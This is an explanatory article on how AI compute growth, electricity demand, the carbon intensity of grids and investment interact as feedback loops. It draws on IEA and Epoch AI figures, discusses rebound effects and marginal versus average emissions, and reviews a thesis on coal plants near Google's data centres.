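# Feedback loops between AI computing growth, the carbon intensity of electricity and investment

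## The quantities involved and what makes a feedback loop

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) spend heavily on computing hardware. The hardware runs on electricity, and much of the world's electricity comes from plants that burn coal or natural gas, so spending on AI affects greenhouse gas emissions. Influence can also run the other way. A rise in electricity prices, a long wait for a grid connection, a new climate law or a good year's revenue may each change how much hardware the companies buy next. When influence runs both ways, the causes form a feedback loop, which is a chain of causes that returns to the quantity it started from. Otherwise, investment affects emissions without being affected by them.

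### Compute, electricity and carbon

"Compute" can mean the number of arithmetic operations that an AI model requires, or the hardware capacity to perform them. Training produces a model by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs are good enough, which takes large numbers of chips weeks or months. Inference means running the finished model for users. One request takes very little compute compared with a training run, but requests continue for as long as people use the model. Training and most inference happen in data centres, which are buildings that house servers and their cooling and electrical equipment. Data centres also host email, video streaming and company records, so their total electricity use overstates AI's share.

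Power is the rate at which a site draws electricity, and energy is the total it draws over a period. A site that constantly draws one gigawatt (GW), roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, consumes 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) in a year, because a year has 8,760 hours. At an average of 60% of full power, it consumes about 5.3 TWh. Grid engineers are mostly concerned with power, because wires and power plants must meet peak demand, while emissions depend on energy.

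AI requires a lot of capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power plants. The International Energy Agency (IEA) is an intergovernmental body that publishes energy statistics and projections. Its report *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) estimates that a cutting-edge AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, including chips, which is five to ten times the cost per kilowatt of a nuclear plant. A one-gigawatt site would therefore cost $40 billion to $50 billion.

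Carbon intensity is the greenhouse gas that power plants emit per unit of electricity, in grams of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour (g/kWh). It comes in several versions, which can differ widely for the same grid; the simplest is the average, a grid's total emissions divided by its total generation. With it, the emissions from running AI come down to one line:

emissions = compute × energy intensity of compute × carbon intensity

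Compute here means the number of operations, and energy intensity means the electricity used per operation, including cooling and other overheads. If hardware performs a trillion operations per joule, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ per kilowatt-hour, then 3.6 × 10²⁹ operations use 100 billion kilowatt-hours (100 TWh). At a carbon intensity of 400 g/kWh, that electricity causes 40 million tonnes of emissions. If compute then quadruples while energy intensity halves and carbon intensity falls by a quarter, emissions rise by a factor of 4 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 1.5, to 60 million tonnes. This calculation leaves out the emissions from making chips and buildings.

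This equation is an identity, true by definition, just as distance equals speed multiplied by time. It therefore doesn't show what causes what. Halving energy intensity is certain to halve emissions only if compute and carbon intensity stay the same, and either may change in response. The IEA estimated that energy use per AI task has dropped by at least a factor of ten annually in recent years, partly because software needs fewer operations for the same task. Yet the electricity consumption of AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025, because usage grew faster than efficiency. The identity holds whether the drop in energy use per task caused the extra usage or the two merely coincided.

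### The present scale

The IEA estimates that data centres of all kinds consumed 485 TWh in 2025, an average draw of about 55 GW. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* puts world consumption that year at 28,600 TWh, so data centres used about 1.7% of it. That share is small but growing quickly. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reported that data-centre demand rose by 17% that year, against 3% for electricity as a whole.

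The IEA projected that data centres would use about 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of world electricity demand. That implies growth of about 14% a year, a little slower than in 2025. AI-focused data centres, meaning those with many accelerators (chips that specialise in the calculations behind AI), more than triple their consumption over the same period to around 465 TWh, nearly half the total. These figures are from the IEA's Base Case, which it builds from server shipments using the computer industry's own projections. The IEA also models a Lift-Off Case with stronger AI adoption, a Headwinds Case with weaker adoption and less investment, and a High Efficiency Case in which people use AI just as much but with less electricity. The cases stay fairly close together until 2030 and diverge widely afterwards, so the 2030 figure is much more reliable than any figure for 2035.

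The IEA also expected data-centre emissions to double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of the power sector's emissions at that date. This implies a starting point near 175 million tonnes. Dividing that by 485 TWh gives a carbon intensity of roughly 360 g/kWh, not far from the round figure of 400 g/kWh in the worked example.

The IEA published newer figures in its annual *World Energy Outlook* in November 2026. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) gave roughly 1,000 TWh for 2030 under the Stated Policies Scenario. Evans (2026) explained in *IEA* that this scenario counts firmly developed policies even if they are not yet in force. The difference between 950 and roughly 1,000 TWh is too small to read much into. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reported that the IEA expects electricity use to double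 and emissions to rise by 70%. By the identity, the projected carbon intensity of data-centre electricity must then fall by about 15% (1.7 divided by 2 is 0.85), which is far too little to offset the growth in demand.

Regional figures differ widely from that average. In 2030, according to Kitson, natural gas will supply around 60% of data-centre electricity in the United States, coal will supply nearly half of the electricity for AI data centres in China, and renewables will meet around 70% of data centres' electricity needs in the European Union. The same chip running the same model can therefore cause very different emissions depending on where it runs.

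### The links and their signs

A link between two quantities is positive if they move in the same direction and negative if they move in opposite directions. The sign of a loop is the product of the signs of its links. A positive loop is reinforcing, meaning it amplifies the initial change, and a negative loop is balancing, meaning it reduces that change. The upper four rows of the table form the chain from investment to carbon intensity, and the lower four are possible return paths.

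| Link | Sign | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI investment → compute | + | Money buys chips and buildings |
| Compute → electricity demand | + | More operations take more electricity, unless energy intensity falls just as fast |
| Electricity demand → power-plant investment | + | Utilities and developers build for the load they expect |
| Power-plant investment → carbon intensity | + or − | New plants may be dirtier or cleaner than the existing mix |
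| Compute → revenue → AI investment | + | Sales pay for hardware and reassure lenders |
| Electricity demand → price → AI investment | usually − | Scarce electricity costs more, and higher costs discourage building |
| Electricity demand → power shortage → AI investment | − | A site without electricity earns nothing |
| Carbon intensity → climate policy → AI investment | − | Dirtier supply invites limits, charges or refusals |

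Investment in power plants could raise or lower the carbon intensity of electricity, because AI companies are driving investment in both renewables and gas. The IEA found that technology companies signed around 40% of all corporate power purchase agreements for renewables in 2025. These are long-term contracts to buy the output of a particular plant. In the United States, developers who do not want to wait for a grid connection are also planning gas plants on their own sites, and the IEA thought that 15 to 27 GW of such plants might power data centres by 2030.

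The most obvious reinforcing loop runs through revenue, and it requires only a working supply from the electricity system. Major model providers reported a fivefold increase in revenue over a year, according to the IEA. But companies spend most of the money for new data centres before the revenue comes in, so much depends on what investors expect. The IEA reported that shares in established cloud companies and chip designers stopped rising in late 2025, largely because shareholders worried that spending was running ahead of income. Planned spending is now too large for the companies to fund from their own balance sheets, so such doubts can slow construction even while sales grow.

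New load can raise or lower electricity prices. In a power system with little spare capacity, it requires new plants, and prices tend to rise. Where a system has surplus capacity, the IEA pointed out, the same load spreads fixed costs over more sales and can lower prices, which makes the price loop reinforcing. A shortage of power plants and lines more clearly limits growth. The IEA put waits for a grid connection at as much as five to ten years in many jurisdictions, and spending more money on a site doesn't make it usable without a connection. The outward chain eases this limit after some years because it leads to new plants and lines.

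Policy is the hardest return link to interpret. The IEA cited a count of 20 US data-centre projects, worth an estimated $98 billion, that were blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025 amid concerns about local impact. Those concerns covered electricity bills as well as the environment, and the count does not separate reactions to carbon from reactions to cost. Governments also encourage data centres, and at least 37 US states had tax incentives for them by late 2025.

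In this map, the revenue, price and shortage loops do not include carbon intensity. A change in carbon intensity can affect AI investment only through policy or companies' own climate targets. If this effect is close to zero, carbon intensity is a result of the other loops and not part of any feedback loop.

### Loop gain

The sign of a loop gives its direction and leaves its strength open. The measure of strength is loop gain, g: the fraction of a first change that comes back after one trip round the loop. Suppose that something outside the loop, such as a fall in interest rates, raises AI investment by 1%. After one trip the loop adds another g%. That addition travels round as well and adds g²%, and so on:

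total change = 1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g)

The series settles at this value if g lies between −1 and 1. The same result follows more quickly from writing the total change T as the original 1% plus the share g of T that the loop returns, which gives T = 1 + gT and hence T = 1/(1 − g).

With a gain of g = 0.3, a 1% change becomes 1/0.7 = 1.43%. With g = −0.5, it becomes 1/1.5 = 0.67%. Reinforcing loops amplify a change greatly only as g approaches 1. A gain of 0.9 turns 1% into 10%. At 1 or above, the sum has no limit, and growth continues until customers, chips or credit run short and g falls. A balancing loop, where g is negative, leaves a smaller change in the same direction once the system has settled.

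The gain, g, is the product of the elasticities along the loop, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by 1%. The price loop can be illustrated with invented but fairly plausible numbers. If AI investment in a region rises by 1%, data-centre demand there also rises by 1%. Data centres make up a tenth of the region's demand, so total demand rises by 0.1%, and the price rises by 0.1% too. If a 1% higher price cuts AI investment by 0.2%, then g = 1 × 0.1 × 1 × (−0.2) = −0.02, which is close to zero. The last elasticity is probably small because electricity costs much less than hardware. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a kilowatt running all year uses about $700 of electricity, so a 10% price rise adds $70 a year to the cost of running a facility that cost at least $40,000 per kilowatt to build.

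If a binding shortage prevents a region from connecting another megawatt, extra investment there produces no extra demand. The total response is then zero, which corresponds to a gain far below −1 in the formula. Companies can build elsewhere, so the worldwide gain is closer to zero than the local one.

When several loops start and end at AI investment and do not otherwise interact, their gains add. A revenue loop with a gain of 0.4 and a shortage loop with a gain of −0.5 have a combined gain of −0.1, so an initial 1% change in investment becomes 0.91%. The balance between loops can shift over time. The IEA moved its Lift-Off Case closer to its Base Case for the years up to 2030, despite booming investment, because it judged that physical limits and local opposition were holding construction back. It expected the physical limits to relax afterwards, which would mean that the balancing loop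 is strong now and weaker in the 2030s.

### Delay

The formula 1/(1 − g) describes where a system settles but leaves out the time each trip around the loop takes. In a balancing loop, long delays can push the system well past that point.

Suppose a region is 5 GW short of generating capacity and its demand stays constant. Each year developers order gas plants to cover half of that year's shortage. If plants arrived at once, the orders would be 2.5 GW, then 1.25 GW, then 0.6 GW, and the shortage would shrink steadily towards zero. But the IEA reported that delivery of a gas turbine can take around five years. With a five-year wait, the shortage stays at 5 GW for five years and developers order 2.5 GW in each of them, or 12.5 GW in all. In the sixth year the first plants start up and halve the shortage, so developers order another 1.25 GW. The gap closes in the seventh year, but plants keep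 arriving until the eleventh, by which time the region has a surplus of 8.75 GW, larger than the original shortage.

Real developers do better than this because they can count plants already on order. But they see one another's plans imperfectly, and the demand they are building for is also uncertain. The IEA noted that data-centre operators often request a larger grid connection than they need at first and fill their buildings gradually. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025. With a five-year wait, a turbine ordered that year starts up around 2030, and its owner will want to run it for decades even if the shortage has ended.

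## How much electricity growing compute needs

AI's electricity demand has grown because the amount of computing has risen much faster than the energy used per computation has fallen. It is hard to judge whether further efficiency gains can close this gap, because they also make AI cheaper, and people may respond by using more of it.

### Growth in compute and in hardware efficiency

The compute used to train the most advanced language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020 (90% range of fourfold to sixfold), according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026. But total electricity use depends on all the chips in operation, and only some of them are used to train these models.

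Hardware capacity has grown more slowly. Since 2024, the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold per year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. These estimates are in H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines by comparing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations with that of Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Real performance can differ from these specifications. The total installed stock of computing power roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

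Inference use seems to be growing faster still. It is usually measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words that a model reads or writes. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the number of tokens processed by Google and by all providers together grows about tenfold per year, while the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold. The token counts mix small models with large ones, so they don't translate directly into operations. Operations don't translate neatly into useful work either. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that in the year to late 2026, capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through long multi-step jobs, grew 4.6-fold while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

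The energy efficiency of the best chips available at each date has improved by about 40% per year, which doubles it every two years, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). The H100 can perform up to 1.4 trillion operations per joule.

### From compute growth to electricity growth

Growth factors combine by division:

electricity growth = compute growth ÷ efficiency growth

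Suppose a group of data centres uses 10 TWh in a year, and its compute grows by a factor of 2.5 over the next year. At the old efficiency it would need 25 TWh. If each joule delivers 1.4 times as many operations, it needs 25/1.4 = 17.9 TWh. Electricity use therefore grows by 79%, and at that rate it doubles about every 14 months. Subtracting the efficiency gain from the compute growth (150% minus 40%) would give 110%, which is too high.

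Real installations have improved a little more slowly than the best chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the performance of leading systems grew 2.5-fold per year and their power needs 2.0-fold, which implies an annual efficiency gain of 25%. OpenAI's data-centre capacity grew from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated that the company's computing power grew about fourfold per year over the same period, so its efficiency rose by about a third annually. At a 25% gain, the data centres in the example would need 20 TWh. A reasonable estimate is therefore that 2.5-fold growth in compute raises electricity use by 80% to 100%.

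The energy a training run uses depends on its duration as well as its power. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that the power required to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every year, and Epoch AI found that training runs have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 per year. Together, these trends imply that energy per run has grown about 2.8-fold a year. Dividing fivefold annual compute growth by a 1.4-fold annual gain in energy efficiency gives 3.6-fold. The results differ because they combine separate trend estimates, each with its own error; using the low end of the range for training compute growth, fourfold, would give 2.9. Epoch AI expects training beyond about nine months to be uneconomic and thinks frontier developers will reach that limit around 2027. After that, further growth in energy per run would have to come from more power.

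The IEA estimates that electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew 50% in 2025, well short of the 80% these trends suggest. Differences in what the estimates count explain some of the gap. Epoch AI calculated that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW, by multiplying each chip's maximum rated power by 2.5 to cover servers, networking and cooling. That assumes every chip is installed and running at full power, whereas the IEA estimates electricity consumed over a whole year. Of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. But a constant lag between sale and operation would lower electricity use without changing its growth rate, so it can't fully explain the gap. New sites that initially run well below their rated power would help to explain it, as would AI chips in buildings that the IEA doesn't classify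 as AI-focused.

The gap matters more for 2030. The IEA's Base Case implies that electricity use by AI-focused data centres will grow by only about 25% a year until then. If efficiency keeps improving by 25% to 40% a year, compute can grow only about 1.6- to 1.7-fold annually, far below the recent rate. Ostrovsky extended the recent trend and found that US AI data centres could demand 100 GW by the end of the decade. Running at an average of 60% of full power, they would use about 525 TWh a year, more than the IEA expects AI-focused data centres to use worldwide. The disagreement is mostly about whether compute growth will slow soon. Some slowdown seems likely because AI capital expenditure was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, but the sales data don't yet show one as sharp as the IEA's figures imply.

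### Energy per operation, per task and in total

Claims about AI's efficiency often slide between three quantities. Energy per operation depends on the hardware and the building around it. Energy per task also depends on how many operations the task takes, and total energy depends on how many tasks people run and of what kind:

total energy = number of tasks × operations per task × energy per operation

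A chip's specification is a poor guide to the second quantity. Ostrovsky estimated that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours and performs roughly 100 trillion calculations to answer a 100-word message. At the H100's peak efficiency, the calculations alone would take about 0.02 watt-hours. The estimate is thirty times higher partly because it includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. Cooling and other equipment add more, and chips spend much of their time waiting for data to arrive from memory while they generate text.

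Hardware gains of 40% account for only a small part of the tenfold annual drop in energy per task that the IEA estimated. The remaining factor of about seven must come mainly from software, including smaller models that match the quality of older, larger ones and better ways of running models.

A tenfold drop in energy per task alongside a 50% rise in total energy would mean fifteen times as many tasks if the tasks had stayed the same, but they changed. The IEA reported that video generation, reasoning and agentic work can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query than simple text. If one in a thousand simple text queries is replaced by one that uses a thousand times more energy, total consumption roughly doubles. The IEA also reported that active users rose threefold and revenue fivefold, which fits a shift towards heavier use per person better than a fifteenfold rise in identical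 queries.

### The rebound effect and the Jevons paradox

The rebound effect is the share of an expected energy saving that disappears because people use more of a service once it becomes more efficient:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

Suppose a service uses 100 units of energy and a new design halves the energy per task, so the expected saving is 50 units. If people respond by running more tasks and consumption ends up at 70, the actual saving is 30 and the rebound is 40%. If it ends up at 120, the saving is −20 and the rebound is 140%. A rebound above 100% is called the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in *The Coal Question* (1865) that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption.

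Whether a software improvement raises or lowers total energy use depends on the price elasticity of demand, whose size, ignoring the minus sign, is ε. If the improvement cuts both the operations and the price per task to a tenth, the number of tasks rises by a factor of 10^ε. Each task uses a tenth of the energy, so total energy use changes by a factor of 10^(ε − 1). It therefore rises only if ε is greater than 1.

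The condition is much stricter for an improvement that saves only electricity. The $40,000 construction cost of a kilowatt, spread over five years, is $8,000 a year, so the $700 spent on electricity each year is about 8% of the total. A 1% cut in electricity per operation therefore lowers the cost of the service by 0.08%, and the Jevons paradox occurs only if 0.08 × ε exceeds 1, which requires an elasticity above 12. Since no plausible demand is that responsive, a better cooling system should save nearly all the electricity that engineers expect, while a better algorithm might not.

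This reasoning assumes that companies can buy as much hardware and electricity as they want. If a site has a fixed grid connection and more work than it can handle, its operator will use any efficiency gain to run more operations on the same power, so the rebound is 100% whatever the elasticity. If chips are scarce and electricity is plentiful, a design that draws less power for the same output saves electricity with almost no rebound.

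Taken at face value, the IEA's numbers imply that AI narrowly meets the condition, since solving 10^(ε − 1) = 1.5 gives an elasticity of about 1.18. But this calculation attributes all the extra use to lower prices and assumes that prices fell as fast as energy per task. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Over the same period, however, the models became far more capable, which would have attracted users even at constant prices.

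Cheaper service can't be the whole explanation for growing use. In the early months of 2026, use kept growing even though the price of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by around 30%, so demand itself must have increased. A broader version of the Jevons argument could still hold. Cheaper operations let developers train larger models, which can do more, so customers want more of them. Ostrovsky gives roughly this explanation for why efficiency savings haven't reduced energy use. It seems plausible, but the evidence shows only that efficiency and total consumption rose together. A cleaner test would track use of one unchanged model before and after a price cut.

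### An AI sector in the GCAM model

Elasticities become even more important in projections that run for decades. Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, added an AI sector to the Global Change Analysis Model (GCAM), which links the economy, energy, land use and emissions and finds the prices at which supply meets demand. The team, at the Korean university KAIST, ran it for the United States up to 2050. Its central equation is the first half of the emissions identity:

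E(t) = S(t) × γ(t)

E is the electricity that AI uses in year t, S is the number of operations, and γ is the energy intensity of compute. The model calculates S from income, prices and two assumed elasticities. The baseline sets the price elasticity at −0.7 and the income elasticity at 2.5, so a 1% rise in income increases demand for AI computing by 2.5%. It also holds γ fixed.

In this baseline, AI data centres use about 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050, when they account for roughly 10% of US electricity. Kim and colleagues also modelled two paths for efficiency. In the *Rapid* case, computing performance doubles every 2.34 years until 2035, and AI's electricity use falls so low that they call the result implausible and treat it as a stress test. In the *Slow* case, performance rises by roughly 180% per decade, and demand falls less far below the baseline. Changing the price elasticity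 to −0.2 or −1.2 changes electricity demand by no more than 5%. Raising the income elasticity to 3.5 increases mid-century demand by about 150%, which would bring it to around 2,100 TWh.

Kim and colleagues' price test gives only weak support to their conclusion that price-based measures would do little to change AI's electricity use, because elasticity affects demand only when prices change. If changing the elasticity by 0.5 alters demand by at most 5%, the price of AI computing in the model can have moved by only about 10%. Chip performance per dollar has improved by 49% per year since 2023, by Epoch AI's estimate. If the price of compute fell in line with that improvement for five years, an elasticity of −0.2 would multiply use by 1.5 and one of −1.2 would multiply it by 11. The test also keeps efficiency fixed, so it can't show a rebound.

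The price elasticities draw on studies of internet services and Bitcoin adoption, and the income elasticities on estimates for comparable service sectors. The appendix justifies income elasticities of 1.6 to 2.0 and describes values up to 2.5 as a more aggressive case, yet the baseline uses 2.5. Even 2.5 looks low for the present. With γ fixed, a doubling of electricity between 2030 and 2050 means that compute also doubles, growing 3.5% per year, whereas the world's stock of compute tripled in 2025 alone. With global income growing by about 3% per year, the income elasticity would have to exceed 30 to reproduce that tripling. The current pace comes from companies adopting a new technology and has little to do with income growth.

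Slow demand growth also explains the implausible result of the *Rapid* case. Efficiency in that case doubles every 2.34 years, or improves by 34% per year, which is realistic and slightly below the trend for leading chips. But the model pairs it with compute growth far below anything seen so far. The figure of 420 TWh for 2030 is more believable, but it isn't independent evidence, since the team doubled its energy coefficient to match observed electricity use and anchored the baseline to existing near-term estimates. The study's most useful finding is that the date when growing demand overtakes efficiency gains can shift by decades if those gains level off early.

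### Why the forecasts of 1999 and 2015 failed

Some past warnings about computing's electricity use relied on estimates that were far too high. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes*, under the title *Dig more coal – the PCs are coming*, that the digital economy could use half of US electricity within a decade. Mills estimated that the internet already used 8%. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found this estimate about eight times too high, largely because Mills had assumed that computers and network equipment drew far more power than they did.

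Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler made a different mistake in *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology* (2015). They scaled up electricity use with data traffic and assumed that efficiency would improve too slowly to offset much of the growth. They projected that communication technology would use 21% of the world's electricity in 2030 in their expected case and 51% in their worst case. Data centres alone would use around 3,000 TWh in the expected case, about three times what the IEA now projects.

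*Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (2020), by Eric Masanet, Arman Shehabi and colleagues, reports that the computing work done in data centres grew 6.5-fold between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose by only about 6%. Electricity use grew so little because servers became more efficient, software let one busy machine replace several mostly idle ones, and companies moved their work from small server rooms to large sites that needed much less cooling per server.

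Some of these lessons still apply. Companies disclose little about their electricity use, and in *Understanding AI Energy Use*, Koomey and Masanet criticise many recent assessments of AI for lacking rigour. Extending a recent growth rate for a decade is as risky as it was in 2015, and growth in chip sales has already fallen from sixfold to 2.5-fold. Software also keeps improving.

The savings from idle servers and wasteful cooling are much harder to repeat. Chips already account for about 40% of the power used in AI data centres, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Even eliminating all the rest, which is impossible, would cut electricity per operation by a factor of 2.5, enough to offset one year of growth at the current rate. Computing work is also growing much faster than it did between 2010 and 2018, when it grew by about 26% per year and a 20% annual fall in energy per unit of work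 was enough to offset it. Offsetting 2.5-fold annual growth would take a 60% fall every year. Data-centre electricity use is no longer flat. It rose 17% in 2025, in line with the IEA's projection.

### Sign, size and delay

The link from compute to electricity is positive. At any given moment its elasticity is close to 1, because 1% more chips of the same kind, at the same utilisation, draw 1% more power. This is the right value for calculating loop gain. Over several years, efficiency improves, so electricity use has risen by roughly 0.6% to 0.8% for each 1% of compute growth. This lower figure describes a trend and would understate how much an extra data centre adds to demand this year.

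A chip starts drawing power soon after it is sold, perhaps one or two quarters later. The cloud company CoreWeave reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of the year it had cut this to weeks. Efficiency gains take longer to have their full effect, because a better chip design saves electricity only once companies install it, and older chips usually stay in service for several years.

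## Average, marginal and long-run carbon intensity

All the power plants on a grid feed the same wires, so nobody can trace a data centre's electricity to a particular plant. Any estimate of the emissions from running a chip therefore depends on the question one wants to answer.

Average carbon intensity is a grid's total emissions divided by its total electricity. It is used to divide responsibility for existing emissions among customers, because multiplying each customer's consumption by the average gives amounts that add up to the plants' total emissions. Marginal carbon intensity is the change in emissions per unit of added demand. The short-run version treats the power plants as fixed and applies to one more hour of load. For a permanent new load, the long-run version also includes changes in which plants companies build or close.

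Companies often report a contract-based figure, which replaces the grid's average carbon intensity with that of the plants they have contracts with. A company that buys as much wind and solar power over a year as it consumes can report zero emissions from its electricity, even though its servers use power from other plants on windless nights.

A region's average carbon intensity can be calculated for its power plants or for its customers, who may also use imported electricity. *Cambium 2024 Scenario Descriptions and Documentation* (Gagnon, Sanchez Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes projections by the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory that separate the two. If half of a region's supply comes from local plants at 400 g/kWh and half from imports at 1,000 g/kWh, its customers' average is 700 g/kWh. If 5% of the electricity is lost on the way to them, their average rises to 737 g per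 kilowatt-hour delivered.

### Dispatch

In a process called dispatch, grid operators start with the plants that are cheapest to run and add more expensive ones until supply meets demand. Wind and solar farms come first because they have no fuel costs, and nuclear plants usually follow. The order of coal and gas plants depends on fuel prices.

In a hypothetical region with 10 GW of demand, wind supplies 2 GW, nuclear plants 3 GW and gas plants 2 GW during one hour, all at their limit. Coal plants with a capacity of 4 GW supply the remaining 3 GW. If gas emits 400 g/kWh and coal 900, emissions in that hour are 800 + 2,700 = 3,500 tonnes, and the average is 350 g/kWh. When a 100 MW data centre starts up, only the coal plants can produce more, so they supply all of its electricity and emit another 90 tonnes an hour. The short-run marginal carbon intensity is therefore 900 g/kWh, more than two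 and a half times the average.

On a windier night, wind might supply 6 GW, nuclear 3 GW and gas the last 1 GW. The average would fall to 40 g/kWh, but gas would supply the data centre's extra demand, at 400 g/kWh. If there was so much wind that the operator had to switch turbines off, the marginal figure would be zero. In practice, some plants take hours to start, and a full transmission line can stop the next cheapest plant's power from reaching the customer. Marginal carbon intensity therefore varies by place as well as by hour.

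Using the wrong measure can cause large errors. Multiplying all 10 GW in the first example by the marginal figure gives 9,000 tonnes, although the plants emitted only 3,500. *One number per hour is not enough* (2026) cites a simulation in which the same mistake assigned customers more than twice the emissions the system produced. In that simulation, moving data centre work according to marginal rates reduced total emissions, while following average rates barely changed or slightly increased them.

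Marginal rates can also be inaccurate for AI because its loads are so large. A marginal rate is exact only as long as the same plants would supply any further demand. In the example, the coal plants have 1 GW to spare. A 2 GW campus would use all of it and also need 1 GW from, say, older gas turbines at 600 g/kWh, so the emissions it adds would average 750 g/kWh, not 900. *One number per hour is not enough* found that in PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, the marginal signal misstates the effect of a 1 GW change in data-centre load in 60% to 83% of hours. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Impact of Data Centers on the Grid* (2025), the engineer Line Roald warned that following either average or marginal signals could increase emissions.

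### How lasting demand changes the power plants

A data centre that will run for many years affects more than the next plant in line. Utilities add it to their forecasts, developers may build new plants, and owners of old plants may decide to keep them open. The long-run marginal figure compares two futures:

long-run marginal carbon intensity = (emissions with the load − emissions without it) ÷ electricity the load uses

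Suppose developers respond to the new load by building enough wind and solar farms to cover five-eighths of its consumption, and gas plants emitting 400 g/kWh supply the rest. The long-run figure is then 0.375 × 400 = 150 g/kWh. If the main effect is instead that a coal plant closes later than planned, the figure is closer to 900 g/kWh. *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (Huang, Deb and Zareipour, 2026) cites planning documents in which the Virginia utility Dominion Energy says that growing demand from data centres and other sources could force it to postpone closing some fossil-fuel plants and build more gas plants.

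Constant new load can be fairly carbon-intensive even in a system with a lot of clean power. In *Large computational load growth*, a student project at Duke University, Cowie-Haskell (2025) simulated additional data centres in California with the existing power plants held fixed. To replace the extra gas generation for 3.5 GW of constant load, the state would have to more than double its nuclear capacity, and that would still avoid only about 86% of the added emissions.

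### Four answers for one data centre

A data centre that draws a constant 100 MW uses 0.876 TWh a year. Multiplying this by four illustrative factors gives very different emissions.

| Measure | Factor (g/kWh) | Emissions (million tonnes a year) | When it is the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 350 | 0.31 | Sharing out the grid's existing emissions |
| Short-run marginal | 900 | 0.79 | Deciding whether to run for another hour, or estimating the effect before the power plants change |
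| Long-run marginal | 150 | 0.13 | Deciding whether to build, once the power plants have had time to adjust |
| Contract-based | 0 | 0 | Reporting what the company has bought |

A data centre can report zero emissions based on its clean electricity contracts, but its net emissions are zero only if those contracts lead to enough additional clean generation to offset all the emissions its load causes.

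*Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) uses annual averages for its own accounts but recommends marginal methods for deciding where or when to run a new data centre. The choice between short-run and long-run marginal rates depends partly on timing. Gagnon and colleagues suggest using the long-run rate for a load's whole life if planners anticipated it. For an unexpected load, they suggest the short-run rate for the first several years and the long-run rate after that.

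Most of a data centre's lifetime emissions can come from the years before the power plants adjust to its demand. Suppose the 100 MW data centre runs for 15 years and the adjustment takes three. Its emissions are 3 × 0.79 + 12 × 0.13 = 3.9 million tonnes, an average of 300 g/kWh, with 60% in the first three years. If the adjustment takes five years, the lifetime average rises to 400 g/kWh. Slow grid connections and turbine deliveries therefore affect emissions even if the same plants are eventually built.

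### Coal plants near Google's data centres

Direct evidence on how grids respond to AI is scarce, because companies rarely publish the hourly electricity use of individual sites. In a Columbia University master's thesis, *The Hidden Environmental Footprints of Large-Scale AI Training*, Choi (2026) looked for a response in the hourly emissions that large US fossil-fuel plants must report. The thesis covers two periods when Google was probably training large language models: November 2021 to February 2022 in Mayes County, Oklahoma (GLaM and PaLM), and May to August 2023 in Council Bluffs, Iowa (Gemini 1.0).

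Choi first worked out which plants were likely to serve each site. Detailed grid data are confidential, so Choi used electricity prices, which diverge between locations when transmission lines fill up. Two places whose congestion costs rise and fall together are probably affected by the same bottlenecks, so Choi used this pattern to score each plant's electrical closeness to the data centre. Only three coal plants in the Iowa analysis and two in the Oklahoma analysis scored high enough to count as close.

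Choi then compared these plants with electrically distant ones using synthetic difference-in-differences. This method builds a weighted mix of distant plants whose emissions moved like those of the close plants before training began. Any gap that opens between the two during training is the estimated effect of the new load.

In the months that Choi counted, each nearby coal plant emitted roughly 105,000 to 160,000 tonnes more CO2 than the comparison implied. Gas plants showed no similar overall increase. Choi estimates the total excess at 0.8 to 1.6 million tonnes. The lower figure covers three months in Oklahoma that were statistically significant at the 5% level. The higher figure adds two months in Iowa that were significant only at the 10% level. Choi argues that training draws power around the clock, which suits coal plants because they run best at a steady output.

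The direction is plausible, but the totals look far too large. At 900 g/kWh, the Oklahoma excess implies that coal output rose by an average of about 410 MW over the three months. Even at a generous 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the 6,144 chips used to train PaLM would have drawn only about 12 MW. In Iowa, the excess for July 2023 implies about 715 MW, while the thesis gives 100 to 300 MW as a plausible range for the entire Google site. Most of the increase must therefore have had another cause, or the comparison plants were a poor guide to what would have happened without the training.

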